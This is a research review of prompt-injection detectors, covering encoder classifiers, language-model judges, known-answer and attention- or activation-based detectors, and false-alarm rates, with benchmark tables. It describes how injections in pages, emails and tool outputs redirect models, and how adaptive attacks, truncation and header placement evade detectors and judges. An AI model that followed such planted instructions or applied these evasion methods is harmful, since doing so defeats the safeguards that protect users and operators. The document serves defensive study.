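A fine-tuned encoder does the embedding and the classifying in one network. An encoder is a language model that takes in a whole text at once and produces vectors, without writing anything. Developers start from one that has already learned general language, usually Microsoft's DeBERTa, and adjust its weights on labelled attacks and clean texts. To check a new text, the detector then does the following:

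1. Cut the text into tokens, at most 512.
2. Compute a vector for each token that also reflects the tokens around it.
3. Turn these vectors into one raw score per label.
4. Convert the raw scores to probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

If the raw scores are 2 for "injection" and −1 for "benign", the exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, and the probability of an injection is 7.39/7.76, or 0.95.

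| Detector | Base model | Parameters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | benign, injection |
| Prompt Guard 1 | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 86 million, plus 192 million for word embeddings | benign, injection, jailbreak |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | mDeBERTa-base | 86 million, without word embeddings | benign, malicious |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | 22 million, without word embeddings | benign, malicious |

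The 184 million parameter count for Protect AI's model comes from PromptLayer's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* and presumably includes the word embeddings, which Meta counts separately. The first three detectors are therefore closer in size than they appear in the table. All four are much smaller than a chat model, so it is practical for an application to run one before every call.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public training datasets by licence. The company added injections that it wrote from research papers, security competitions and user feedback. When the user timesler asked for more information in the thread *Details of training dataset(s)*, the company said it had to balance transparency against confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't always tell whether a test reuses training texts. For instance, one small dataset in Ayub and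 Majumdar's collection is also on Protect AI's list.

Protect AI measured 99.7% recall and 91.6% precision for its detection model on 20,000 prompts from datasets the model had not trained on. These figures and the reported accuracy of 95.25% imply that the model flagged about 9% of the clean prompts. It works only in English and doesn't detect jailbreaks. The company also advises against running it on an operator's own instructions, where it raises false alarms, presumably because that text also consists of instructions to a model.

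Meta trained Prompt Guard on public collections of web text, ordinary prompts, injections and jailbreaks, and added synthetic injections and attacks from its own attempts to break earlier versions. For the second generation it also changed the training objective, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's model card. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label. Minimising it rewards ever more extreme scores on the training texts. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy:

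*E* = −log Σ exp(raw score)

The sum runs over the labels. Raw scores of 2 and −2 give an energy of about −2, and scores of 10 and −10 give about −10. Training now penalises large negative energies on benign examples, which discourages the detector from becoming overconfident about the clean texts it has seen. Meta credits this change with most of the improvement at a 1% false positive rate.

The first Prompt Guard's score for third-party content is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to "injection" and "jailbreak", according to Meta's *Model Card*. In Meta's example, a tool result that directs the user to an outside site to reset a password scores 0.97, and a harmless result scores 0.02.

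Given how Meta defines the labels, the first Prompt Guard should flag the headphone sentence in a web page and the second should pass it. Whether Protect AI's model flags it depends on whether enough requests of this kind were labelled as injections in its training data.

An encoder also can't flag a sentence it never receives. The 512-token limit is roughly 400 English words, and Protect AI's sample code discards everything after that. If the headphone page has 3,000 words and the injection is at the bottom, the classifier never checks the injection. Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel.

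### Language-model judges and the Gemini tests

A language-model judge is a general language model that is given a description of prompt injection and asked whether a text fits it. It outputs yes or no, or the probability of each. Rebuff used GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. The operator can change the description without training anything, and can include the user's request, which the encoders above don't take into account. A judge told to look for any instruction to the model would probably flag the headphone sentence, while one told to look for hostile commands might not.

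Shi and colleagues tested two judges on the emails they had used for the perplexity filter. The first was a separate model, in most experiments ShieldGemma, which Google built to moderate content. They gave it the rule that a chatbot must follow only the user's instructions, along with the full prompt, the response or both, and asked whether the chatbot had broken the rule. The judge flagged a case if "yes" was more probable than "no". In the second method, self-reflection, they briefly explained prompt injection to Gemini itself and then asked it the question.

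| Judge | Model under attack | Actor Critic detected | Beam Search detected | TAP detected | FPR on spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.6% | 71.1% | 89.0% | 82.1% |
| Prompted classifier | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.6% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 31.1% |
| Self-reflection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.1% | 68.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Self-reflection | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 2% |

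The two judges had similar detection rates but very different false positive rates. With Flash, the prompted classifier flagged spam without injections more often than emails with Actor Critic injections, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that an email contained no injection.

Shi and colleagues think ShieldGemma raised the false alarms because it had been fine-tuned to find harmful content, which spam resembles. A separate test supports this: ShieldGemma raised no false alarms with Gemma 2, a small open model, on authentic emails without injections. But this doesn't explain the gap between 82% with Flash and 31% with Pro, since the spam was the same. The classifier's prompt also included the chatbot's response, so differences between the two models' summaries may have mattered. Shi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a classifier specifically on prompt injection. They also suggest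 setting a threshold on the probability of "yes" to reach a chosen FPR, though they hadn't tried it.

Self-reflection with Flash was better than its detection rates suggest, because many of the injections it missed would have failed anyway. It caught between 91% and 99% of the injections that would have succeeded.

The weakness of self-reflection was its sensitivity to the prompt. Three descriptions of prompt injection gave detection rates from 22.8% to 81.6%. Detection also rose by 68.2% when Gemini analyzed the full prompt, including the user's request, instead of just the email. For the prompted classifier, Shi and colleagues had instead guessed that analyzing the email alone might improve results. The self-reflection result seems more natural, because whether an instruction is out of place depends on what the user asked for.

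### When the text addresses the judge

A language-model judge receives its own instructions and the text it is checking as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker can inject the judge too by including an instruction meant for it in that text. Shi and colleagues list this vulnerability among the limitations of their prompted classifier. Gakh and Bahsi found a way to bypass the judge in Rebuff and proposed a fix.

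Most measurements of the problem come from judges that grade essays, code or chatbot answers. Maloyan and Namiot tried four attacks on five models, with 200 cases per combination, and counted an attack as successful if the score moved by at least two points or the verdict changed. The attacks succeeded 25% to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 47% to 74% of the time against three smaller open models. All five models are now old, and changing a grade is a different task from hiding from a detector. The results still show that a judge can follow instructions in the material it is judging.

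Putting another detector in front of the judge does not reliably protect it. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of three such detectors against JudgeDeceiver, which uses an automated search to write injections for judges. Two of the detectors measured perplexity, and the third checked whether the text distracted a model from a simple task with a known answer. The three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that command the judge from attacks that shift its verdict through the content itself. Filters can recognise the first kind by its wording. The paper proposes comparing the verdicts of several models to counter the second.

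A more thorough defense is to keep the suspect text away from the checker. Shi and colleagues built a checker that receives only the user's request and the action Gemini proposes, and assesses whether the action is plausible. If the user asked for a summary of an email and Gemini proposes to send an email, the checker can detect the mismatch without access to the email that caused it.

They tested this checker on Gemini 2.0 against adaptive attacks, alongside the two judges described above. The figures are attack success rates:

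| Defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 54.6% | 66.2% | 26.0% |
| Prompted classifier | 5.0% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Request and action only | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Self-reflection was clearly the worst of the three, although it had been the more convincing judge in the earlier tests. The prompted classifier's low rates are harder to interpret, because a detector that flags a large share of clean emails will also stop many attacks. The same caution applies to the third row, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that checker flags legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request.

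The checker has other limits. If the user asks Gemini to forward work emails and an injection changes the recipient, forwarding still looks plausible. An attacker can also reach the checker with an injection that gets Gemini to write a second injection into the proposed action. Shi and colleagues suggest redacting or paraphrasing the action before the checker reads it. In the headphone example, the injection changes only the wording of a summary that the user did ask for, so a checker that looks for implausible actions has nothing to flag.

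### PromptSleuth: comparing tasks

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, start from the idea that attackers can change the wording of an injection indefinitely but always want the model to perform a task it wasn't given. Their detector therefore compares tasks. It takes the operator's instructions and the incoming text, and one language model does three things:

1. List the tasks in each, describing every task in two to five words.
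2. Label each pairing of an operator's task with an incoming task as related or unrelated.
3. Report an injection if any pairing is unrelated.

If an assistant's job is "email management", the task "reply to email" is related to that job, but "send API token" is not (an API token is a secret key that gives a program access to a service). Describing the token in other words doesn't change this if the short summary still shows an unrelated task.

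Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode is more lenient. It reports an injection only if some task, whether the operator's or an incoming one, is unrelated to all the others. Suppose an assistant has two jobs, "summarise web pages" and "manage calendar", and the user asks it to summarise a page and add a meeting. Each request is related to one job but not the other, so the three steps above flag the input. The pseudocode passes it because every task is related to at least one other.

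On the headphone page, the model would compare the user's task, "summarise reviews", with the injected one, "recommend product". It could reasonably call these related, since many review summaries end with a recommendation. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a test case in which the user wants the cheapest hotel and the injection asks for the most expensive, because both tasks amount to "book hotel". They suggest that operators define more precisely what the model may do.

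The benchmark has three tiers. The easy tier uses known attack techniques with one task per input and largely reproduces a benchmark from DataSentinel, a detector that relies on a fine-tuned model. The medium tier adds new techniques, including emotional appeals and threats. Inputs in the hard tier mix several legitimate and injected tasks.

Earlier detectors made many more errors in the harder tiers. PromptArmor, which also asks a language model to find injections, missed 3.7% of the attacks in the easy tier, 12% in the medium tier and 35% in the hard tier, where it also wrongly flagged 12% of the clean inputs. DataSentinel made no errors in the easy tier. In the medium tier it missed 55% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean inputs, and in the hard tier it missed 28% and flagged every clean input.

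For PromptSleuth itself, Wang and colleagues report results on DataSentinel's benchmark, which stands in for the easy tier, and a combined result for all three tiers. They don't report the medium and hard tiers separately. They also tested PromptSleuth on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants that use tools. Each cell gives the FPR, then the FNR.

| Test set | PromptArmor | PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini |
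|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's benchmark | 0.7%, 3.7% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| All three tiers | 9.3%, 8.3% | 14.5%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | 3.6%, 11.7% | 2.9%, 5.3% | 2.4%, 3.4% |

The figures for the whole benchmark are remarkable but inconsistent with those for its three tiers. DataSentinel's overall FNR is 66.7%, higher than in any single tier, and an average of the three can't exceed the highest. The overall and tier figures must come from different runs or different samples, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how PromptSleuth would do on the hard tier alone. AgentDojo, which other researchers designed, is probably the better guide.

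The method's performance depends heavily on which model writes the summaries. GPT-4.1-mini raised false alarms mainly when the data contained text that looked like a task, which the model then listed as one. Many ordinary documents, such as recipes and manuals, are full of such text. The weaker GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of the attacks in a small test of 43. Asking for explicit reasoning didn't help consistently, and with GPT-4.1-mini it raised the share of attacks missed from 0% to 14.9%. GPT-5-mini made the fewest errors on the larger sets but took an average of 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini.

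PromptSleuth's model also has to read the suspect text, so an attacker can write instructions to it, as with any other judge. Wang and colleagues keep the detector's instructions in a separate part of the prompt and tell the model to treat the input as data. They write that this prevents an injection from bypassing the defence. This is the same kind of marking that David C described as adding a distinction the technology lacks. Shi and colleagues' results for self-reflection suggest that attacks aimed at the detector could raise its error rates considerably.

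## Detectors that watch the model reading the text, 2023 to 2026

A language-model judge that follows instructions in the text it is checking gives the wrong verdict. Known-answer detection uses this weakness to detect injections. It gives a model a trivial task, adds the suspect text, and checks whether the model still does the task. Later detectors look for a similar effect in the numbers the model computes internally while reading.

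These methods measure a text's effect on a model, so they should depend less on an injection's wording than a classifier does. Several made almost no errors in their original tests. Retests since 2025 have found much higher error rates, partly because a threshold that suits one set of texts can fail on another.

### Known-answer detection

The investor Yohei Nakajima proposed known-answer detection in a Twitter post in 2022. It works as follows:

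1. Generate a random key, for example seven letters.
2. Write an instruction that tells a model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. Append the suspect text and run the model.
4. Flag the text if the key is missing from the output.

The model should repeat the key after reading a page of ordinary headphone reviews. If the page also orders the model to print a web address, the model may print the address instead of the key. The attacker can't plant the right answer in the page without knowing the key.

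Liu and colleagues compared ten defences in 2023 and found that this method was the best of the five detectors, though it often missed a large share of the injections. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model that does the repeating. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the key as a score and measured an AUC of 0.99 with Mistral 7B but 0.27 with Gemma 2 on the same benchmark. An AUC that low means Gemma 2 tended to give the key a higher probability after an injected text than after a clean one.

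A model that resists injections makes a poor checker, because it repeats the key even when the text contains an injection. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign to ignore instructions in data. Under an adaptive attack, these checkers missed 99% and 95% of the injections. The same model also ran the application, and 5% and 4% of the missed injections got it to do the attacker's task, because a model can ignore an instruction while repeating a key but follow it while doing another task, such as checking a post for hate speech.

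### DataSentinel: training a checker that is easy to distract

DataSentinel keeps the known-answer test but fine-tunes the checker to lose the key more readily when a text contains an injection. The training simulates an attacker who tries to evade the checker. Its objective is

min over *g* of { mean [ max over *x̃* of ( −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x̃*)) − α × ℓ(*y*, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*)) ) ] + β × mean [ ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*)) ] }

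Here *g* is the checker, *f* the application's model, *k* the key, *d* the instruction to repeat it, and *s* the user's instruction. The clean text is *x*, its injected version is *x̃*, and *y* is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the desired output, so it is small when the model is likely to produce that output. The first mean is over pairs of a user's task and an injected task, and the second is over clean texts. The weights α and β are both 1 by default.

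- The attacker and the defender compete over −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x̃*)). The attacker makes it large by finding a text after which the checker still returns the key. Training makes it small, so that the key gets lost.
- The term −α × ℓ(*y*, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*)) affects only the attacker, since *g* doesn't appear in it. It penalises texts that evade the checker but wouldn't work on the application.
- The last term, β × ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*)), trains the checker to return the key after a clean text, which keeps the FPR down.

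Solving this exactly is impractical, so Liu and colleagues approximate it in three rounds. In each round, the GCG search program adjusts a short string placed between the host text and the injection, and ordinary training then adjusts the checker. With 500 news-summarising tasks and a Mistral model of seven billion parameters, this took about three hours and cost $0.90 in rented computing.

The tests of DataSentinel covered 35,700 injected texts from seven tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of the injections in any combination of task and attack. Known-answer detection with the original Mistral model flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of one kind of optimised injection.

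Training with the simulated attacker improved detection of one hand-written adaptive attack on grammar-correction texts. A version trained without it missed 98% of the injections, while the full version missed none.

When the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, an adaptive attack got 87% of its injections past DataSentinel's checker, compared with at most 6% for the other tasks. The attacker doesn't need an instruction in this case. If the user asks whether a review is positive, the attacker can change the model's answer by adding opinionated text, which contains no instruction for the checker to follow. The checker can also flag a harmless document, since a harmless instruction can keep the checker from returning the key just as a hostile one can.

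### Attention that moves to the injection

The remaining detectors use numbers from inside the model. Hung and colleagues' Attention Tracker uses the model's attention heads, the components (often hundreds of them) that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one.

Hung and colleagues looked at the last token of the input, which most directly influences the answer, and added up the attention each head gave from that token to the user's instruction. On clean inputs, some heads gave the instruction a large share of their attention. When the data contained an injection, that share fell and the attention moved to the injected instruction. They call this shift the distraction effect.

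To find the heads that show the effect, they took 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, made a second copy of each with a simple injection, and kept a head only if

μ(clean) − 4σ(clean) > μ(injected) + 4σ(injected)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on clean inputs and 0.20 on injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The two sides are 0.48 and 0.36, so the head stays in. In Llama 3 8B only 0.3% of the heads passed, which is about three of 1,024. On one test set, these few heads gave an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

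The detector averages the chosen heads' attention to the instruction and flags the input if this focus score is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues give no value for the threshold. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the program Hung and colleagues released differs from the formula in their paper. The program divides each head's attention to the instruction by its attention to the instruction and the data combined.

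### Activations before and after the text

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The last token's activation depends on all the tokens before it, and the model uses that activation to predict the next token.

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduces TaskTracker, which detects task drift, meaning any departure from the user's task that outside text causes. TaskTracker records the last token's activation once when the model has read only the user's task and again when it has also read the suspect text. Both times, the prompt asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but TaskTracker records the activation before the model writes anything. A linear classifier then uses the difference between the two activations to judge whether the model has drifted. TaskTracker records every layer, and the choice of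 which layers to use is a setting to tune.

The training texts were Wikipedia paragraphs with an extra task at the start, in the middle or at the end. None of these tasks was a jailbreak or a malicious request, but the classifier recognised both in the test set. The signal also seemed to depend on how the model reacted to the text. A question phrased as a direct command registered as drift more than the same question occurring naturally in a text. Warning the model that the text contained instructions it should ignore made the signal much weaker.

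PIShield (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on the suspect text alone, without comparing it with the user's task, and applies logistic regression to the last token's activation at one layer. To choose that layer, the researchers trained a classifier for each layer on 20,000 texts, half of them with an injected instruction. They kept the layer with the best accuracy on texts held back from training, which was not the final layer. PIShield flags a text if the estimated probability of an injection is above 0.5. No layer worked well in a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions.

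PVDetector, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, is for assistants with a single purpose. Suppose the operator's instructions restrict an assistant to recipes. The detector then needs examples of permitted and forbidden questions, but none of attacks:

1. Run the model on 30 off-topic and 30 on-topic questions. At each layer, subtract the mean on-topic activation from the mean off-topic one. The difference, *v*, is the policy-violation vector.
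2. Score a new question at each layer as (*h* · *v*)/|*v*|, where *h* is its last token's activation. This measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *v*.
3. Use only layers where the average gap between off-topic and on-topic scores is at least as large as at the final layer.
4. Combine the scores into the area under their curve across those layers, and flag the question if the area exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 1% of 100 permitted questions.

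The words closest to the vectors in the model's vocabulary included "sorry", "cannot" and "irrelevant". An injection can get the recipe assistant to answer a question about recycling, but it doesn't erase this signal. In the later layers, injected questions scored lower than plain off-topic ones but still well above permitted ones.

The original results look excellent, although the texts were mostly short:

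| Detector | Texts in the original tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Seven language tasks, mostly single sentences and short messages | FPR 0% to 1%, FNR 0% to 7% |
| Attention Tracker | Five of the same tasks, and a collection of short prompts from the company deepset | AUC 0.97 to 1.00 |
| TaskTracker | Question-answering passages of one or several paragraphs | AUC above 0.99 |
| PIShield | Six sets of clean texts and eight of injected ones, from short passages to long documents | Average FPR 0.5%, average FNR 1.4% |
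| PVDetector | Short questions to a recipe assistant | FPR 0.3% to 2.7%, FNR 0% to 0.3% |

The PVDetector row covers direct injection only. Setting its threshold from 100 examples gave only rough control over the false positive rate (FPR). The target was 1%, but the rate reached 2.7% with one model and 3.7% for another assistant, which monitored a factory line.

### The critical evaluation of 2025

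In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) criticised how researchers tested such defences. Some papers reported only an AUC, many tried few kinds of injected task, and most skipped adaptive attacks. The team retested Attention Tracker and Meta's first Prompt Guard on Open-Prompt-Injection, which covers the seven tasks used for DataSentinel, and on MMLU-PI, which they built from multiple-choice exam questions.

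| Detector | Benchmark | FPR | FNR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Open-Prompt-Injection | 89% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Prompt Guard | MMLU-PI | 84% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Attention Tracker | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 0% | 69% | 1.00 |

In the last row, some threshold would have separated clean and injected exam questions almost perfectly. The one in use was wrong for these questions, although it had made no errors on the other benchmark. An operator facing a new kind of text has no labelled injections for choosing the right threshold.

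Setting the threshold on clean inputs from the application itself helps, but the detector can still miss many attacks. Wang and colleagues set Attention Tracker's threshold this way in their PVDetector tests. On the recipe assistant, Attention Tracker missed at most 5% of any type of attack with Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 27% with Qwen2.5 7B. On the factory assistant, it missed 79% of one type of attack even with Llama.

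The adaptive attack was more effective. Jia and colleagues used a search program to optimise a string placed before the injection, so that the focus score would look normal and the model would give the attacker's answer. Attention Tracker then missed 66% of the injections on Open-Prompt-Injection and 100% on MMLU-PI. When the program could also alter the injected instruction, the miss rate on Open-Prompt-Injection rose to 96%, because the altered text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction. The samples were small, at 50 and 25 cases. But every injection that evaded the detector also got the model to give the attacker's answer, so the focus score can look normal even when an injection succeeds.

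Defences that change the model fared little better in the same evaluation. The StruQ and SecAlign papers had tested mainly with a single injected instruction and reported that optimised attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. In this evaluation, which used varied tasks, such attacks scored an average of between 0.24 and 0.88 out of 1 on the injected task.

### Is the signal the same thing as the effect?

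The best argument for these detectors is that an attacker should have to choose between evading them and controlling the model. Some evidence supports this. Hung and colleagues found that the types of attack that succeeded more often drew more of the model's attention away from the user's instruction. PVDetector missed no injections in an adaptive test on 50 questions, and the attack's success rate fell below 5% as the attacker's search gave more weight to evasion. PIShield missed at most 2% of injections in a similar test by Zou and colleagues.

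The Attention Tracker result shows that this trade-off isn't guaranteed. The teams that built PIShield and PVDetector also ran the adaptive tests on them, and the search against PIShield ran for only 100 steps. A longer or better search might defeat them, as Jia and colleagues defeated Attention Tracker.

There is also some doubt about what the signals measure. PIShield responds to the presence of an instruction, whether or not the model would follow it. It can therefore catch injections that stay close to the user's task, such as an order to answer the user's question wrongly, which a task-drift detector may miss. But it also raises false alarms on texts that legitimately contain instructions, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The request to recommend one pair of headphones over all others is an instruction, so PIShield might catch it, but it might equally flag a reviewer who urges readers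 to buy that pair. DataSentinel had this problem in the PVDetector tests, where it flagged 37% to 40% of the permitted questions to the recipe assistant. The comparison was harsh, because DataSentinel is meant for data and a user's question is itself an instruction.

The signal can also change with the kind of text. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on 51 cases from AgentDojo, where the injection sits in the long, structured output of a tool. Its average AUC across five models was 0.57, close to chance. In one of the models, about 42% of the attention heads gave the user's instruction *more* attention when an injection was present, the reverse of what the method assumes. A version that could use both kinds of heads reached 0.94 after training on other AgentDojo cases but only 0.62 after training on the original synthetic sentences, so finding the signal took examples from the same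 setting.

Classifiers trained on activations may be even more sensitive to the setting. Kawasaki and Lee trained one on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, and the average AUC was 0.58. They used the final layer, which Zou and colleagues had found was not the best, so PIShield might transfer better. In the PIShield tests on several kinds of short text, TaskTracker missed between 9% and 69% of the injections, and Attention Tracker missed between 53% and 100%. On long documents, both flagged most of the clean texts, as DataSentinel did.

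Only the developer of a closed model can read the attention or activations that these detectors need. An application built on a closed model can run PIShield on a small open model instead, but the detector then measures how the text affects the small model, not the application's own. Known-answer detection and DataSentinel need no internal access, but they require an extra model call. DataSentinel's call took about 1.6 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 15.3 seconds per task for the application's own model. PIShield took 0.03 seconds in its own tests, on different hardware.

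Attention Tracker adds almost no time if the application already runs an open model, but it needs far more memory. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a classifier on activations. The software stores a table for every attention head with one row and one column per token, so doubling the input length quadruples the size of each table. The detector uses only the last row of each table, so storing just that row could avoid most of the extra memory.

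## False alarms at thresholds a real system can bear, 2025 to 2026

Most web pages and emails contain no injection, so a detector in everyday use checks mostly clean text. Suppose it checks a million documents, 100 of which contain injections, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 injections but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean documents, so fewer than one in 100 flagged documents contains an injection.

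If a share π of all documents contain an injection, the share of flags that are right is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is tiny, raising recall barely improves precision. In the example, perfect recall would catch ten more injections, but precision would stay below 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, and few tests include enough clean texts to measure a rate that low.

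### How rare injections are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. At that rate, only about one in 1,400 of the example detector's flags would be correct.

The true rate is probably higher, because the search could find only injections that used one of 3,963 phrases typical of attacks. The researchers searched for phrases because running a classifier on a billion pages would have cost too much. They then checked the matches, largely by hand, and more than half of the 27,860 were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The search misses injections that are mild, disguised, in an image or in a language other than English. The crawl also contains few pages that require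 a login, and it can miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons.

About 45% of the injections they counted were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Those injections would never reach a detector that reads a page's text. The injections were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits. These counts don't give a rate for email, where an attacker can pick a victim and write to them directly.

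### PromptShield and the first Prompt Guard

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for measuring detectors at low false positive rates. Its roughly 24,000 test texts include ordinary chat messages, clean application tasks, and application tasks with an injected instruction.

At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the injections and flagged 2.9% of the clean texts. Lowering the false positive rate to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which cut recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

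The gap probably comes from differences in what the two teams tested. The texts in PromptShield include the operator's own instructions, but Prompt Guard's injection label is meant only for third-party content. Jacob and colleagues also counted only texts that Prompt Guard classified as injections, so an attack it labelled a jailbreak may have counted as a miss. Some of their attacks add a new task at the end of the data with no attempt to override the old one. The 22.8% therefore probably understates how well Prompt Guard works when used as Meta intended, but it is a reason for caution when running it on all of an application's input.

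The extreme threshold is harder to excuse because it means many of Prompt Guard's false alarms had scores very close to 1, so an operator couldn't remove them by raising the threshold a little.

Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 texts. It did far better than the earlier detectors, the best of which caught 20.4% at a 1% FPR. The last three columns below apply its results to the million documents with 100 injections:

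| FPR | PromptShield's recall | Injections caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Even in the last row, where the detector misses more than half of the injections, over 90% of its flags are wrong. The real figures may be worse, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which they later regretted. At an FPR of 0.05%, the detector also wrongly flags at most 12 of the test texts, so a few unusual texts could shift the threshold considerably. Model size matters too, since a version built on DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters instead of eight billion, caught only 43.2% of injections at a 1% FPR.

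A developer can raise the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only on material from third parties, where injections are less rare. A company that offers a model to the public and screens all its traffic would check a vast number of ordinary chats, in which users have little reason to attack themselves.

### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

Some false alarms occur because harmless prompts contain words common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured this over-defence with NotInject, a set of 339 such prompts. To find the words, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then used one, two or three of the remaining words in each harmless prompt, such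 as a question about whether a programmer can ignore a warning.

Li and Liu report accuracies, which the table converts into the share of texts flagged:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
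| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The Prompt Guard row probably includes the injection label, which isn't meant for prompts like these. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for detecting harmful content, shows that a detector can do well on NotInject by flagging very little.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder. They trained it to rely less on single words:

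1. Train the detector on ordinary labelled data.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token can't be an attack, so any token that it flags is one it has learned to distrust.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts that contain random combinations of those tokens.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train again from scratch.

This cut the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The detector had to be retrained from scratch, because when Li and Liu continued training the existing one on the new texts, it still flagged 31.9% of the NotInject prompts. A standard method for discouraging such shortcuts reduced false alarms about as much, but it also cut the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

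The improvement on NotInject may be somewhat overstated, since the same model and prompt template produced both the test prompts and the corrective training texts. InjecGuard also flagged 14.3% of the other harmless texts, slightly more than Protect AI's detector did. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested other detectors on 872 harmless texts from outside sources, many with security vocabulary. None combined an F1 score of at least 0.95 with an FPR of 10% or less, and the lowest FPR at that F1 score or above was about 23%.

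### Clean text from tools and documents

False alarms can also come from text with no attack words. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text an AI agent receives from its tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any language model or attacker, which produced 339 outputs that were certain to be clean.

PIGuard, which gives the same scores as InjecGuard, flagged 29.5% of the benign tool outputs. One was a short confirmation that a password had been updated, which scored 1.00. A task usually needs several tool calls and one flag can stop it, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the outputs. Formatting caused some of PIGuard's false alarms. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names and leaving only the values cut its false positive rate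 from 20.0% to 6.7%.

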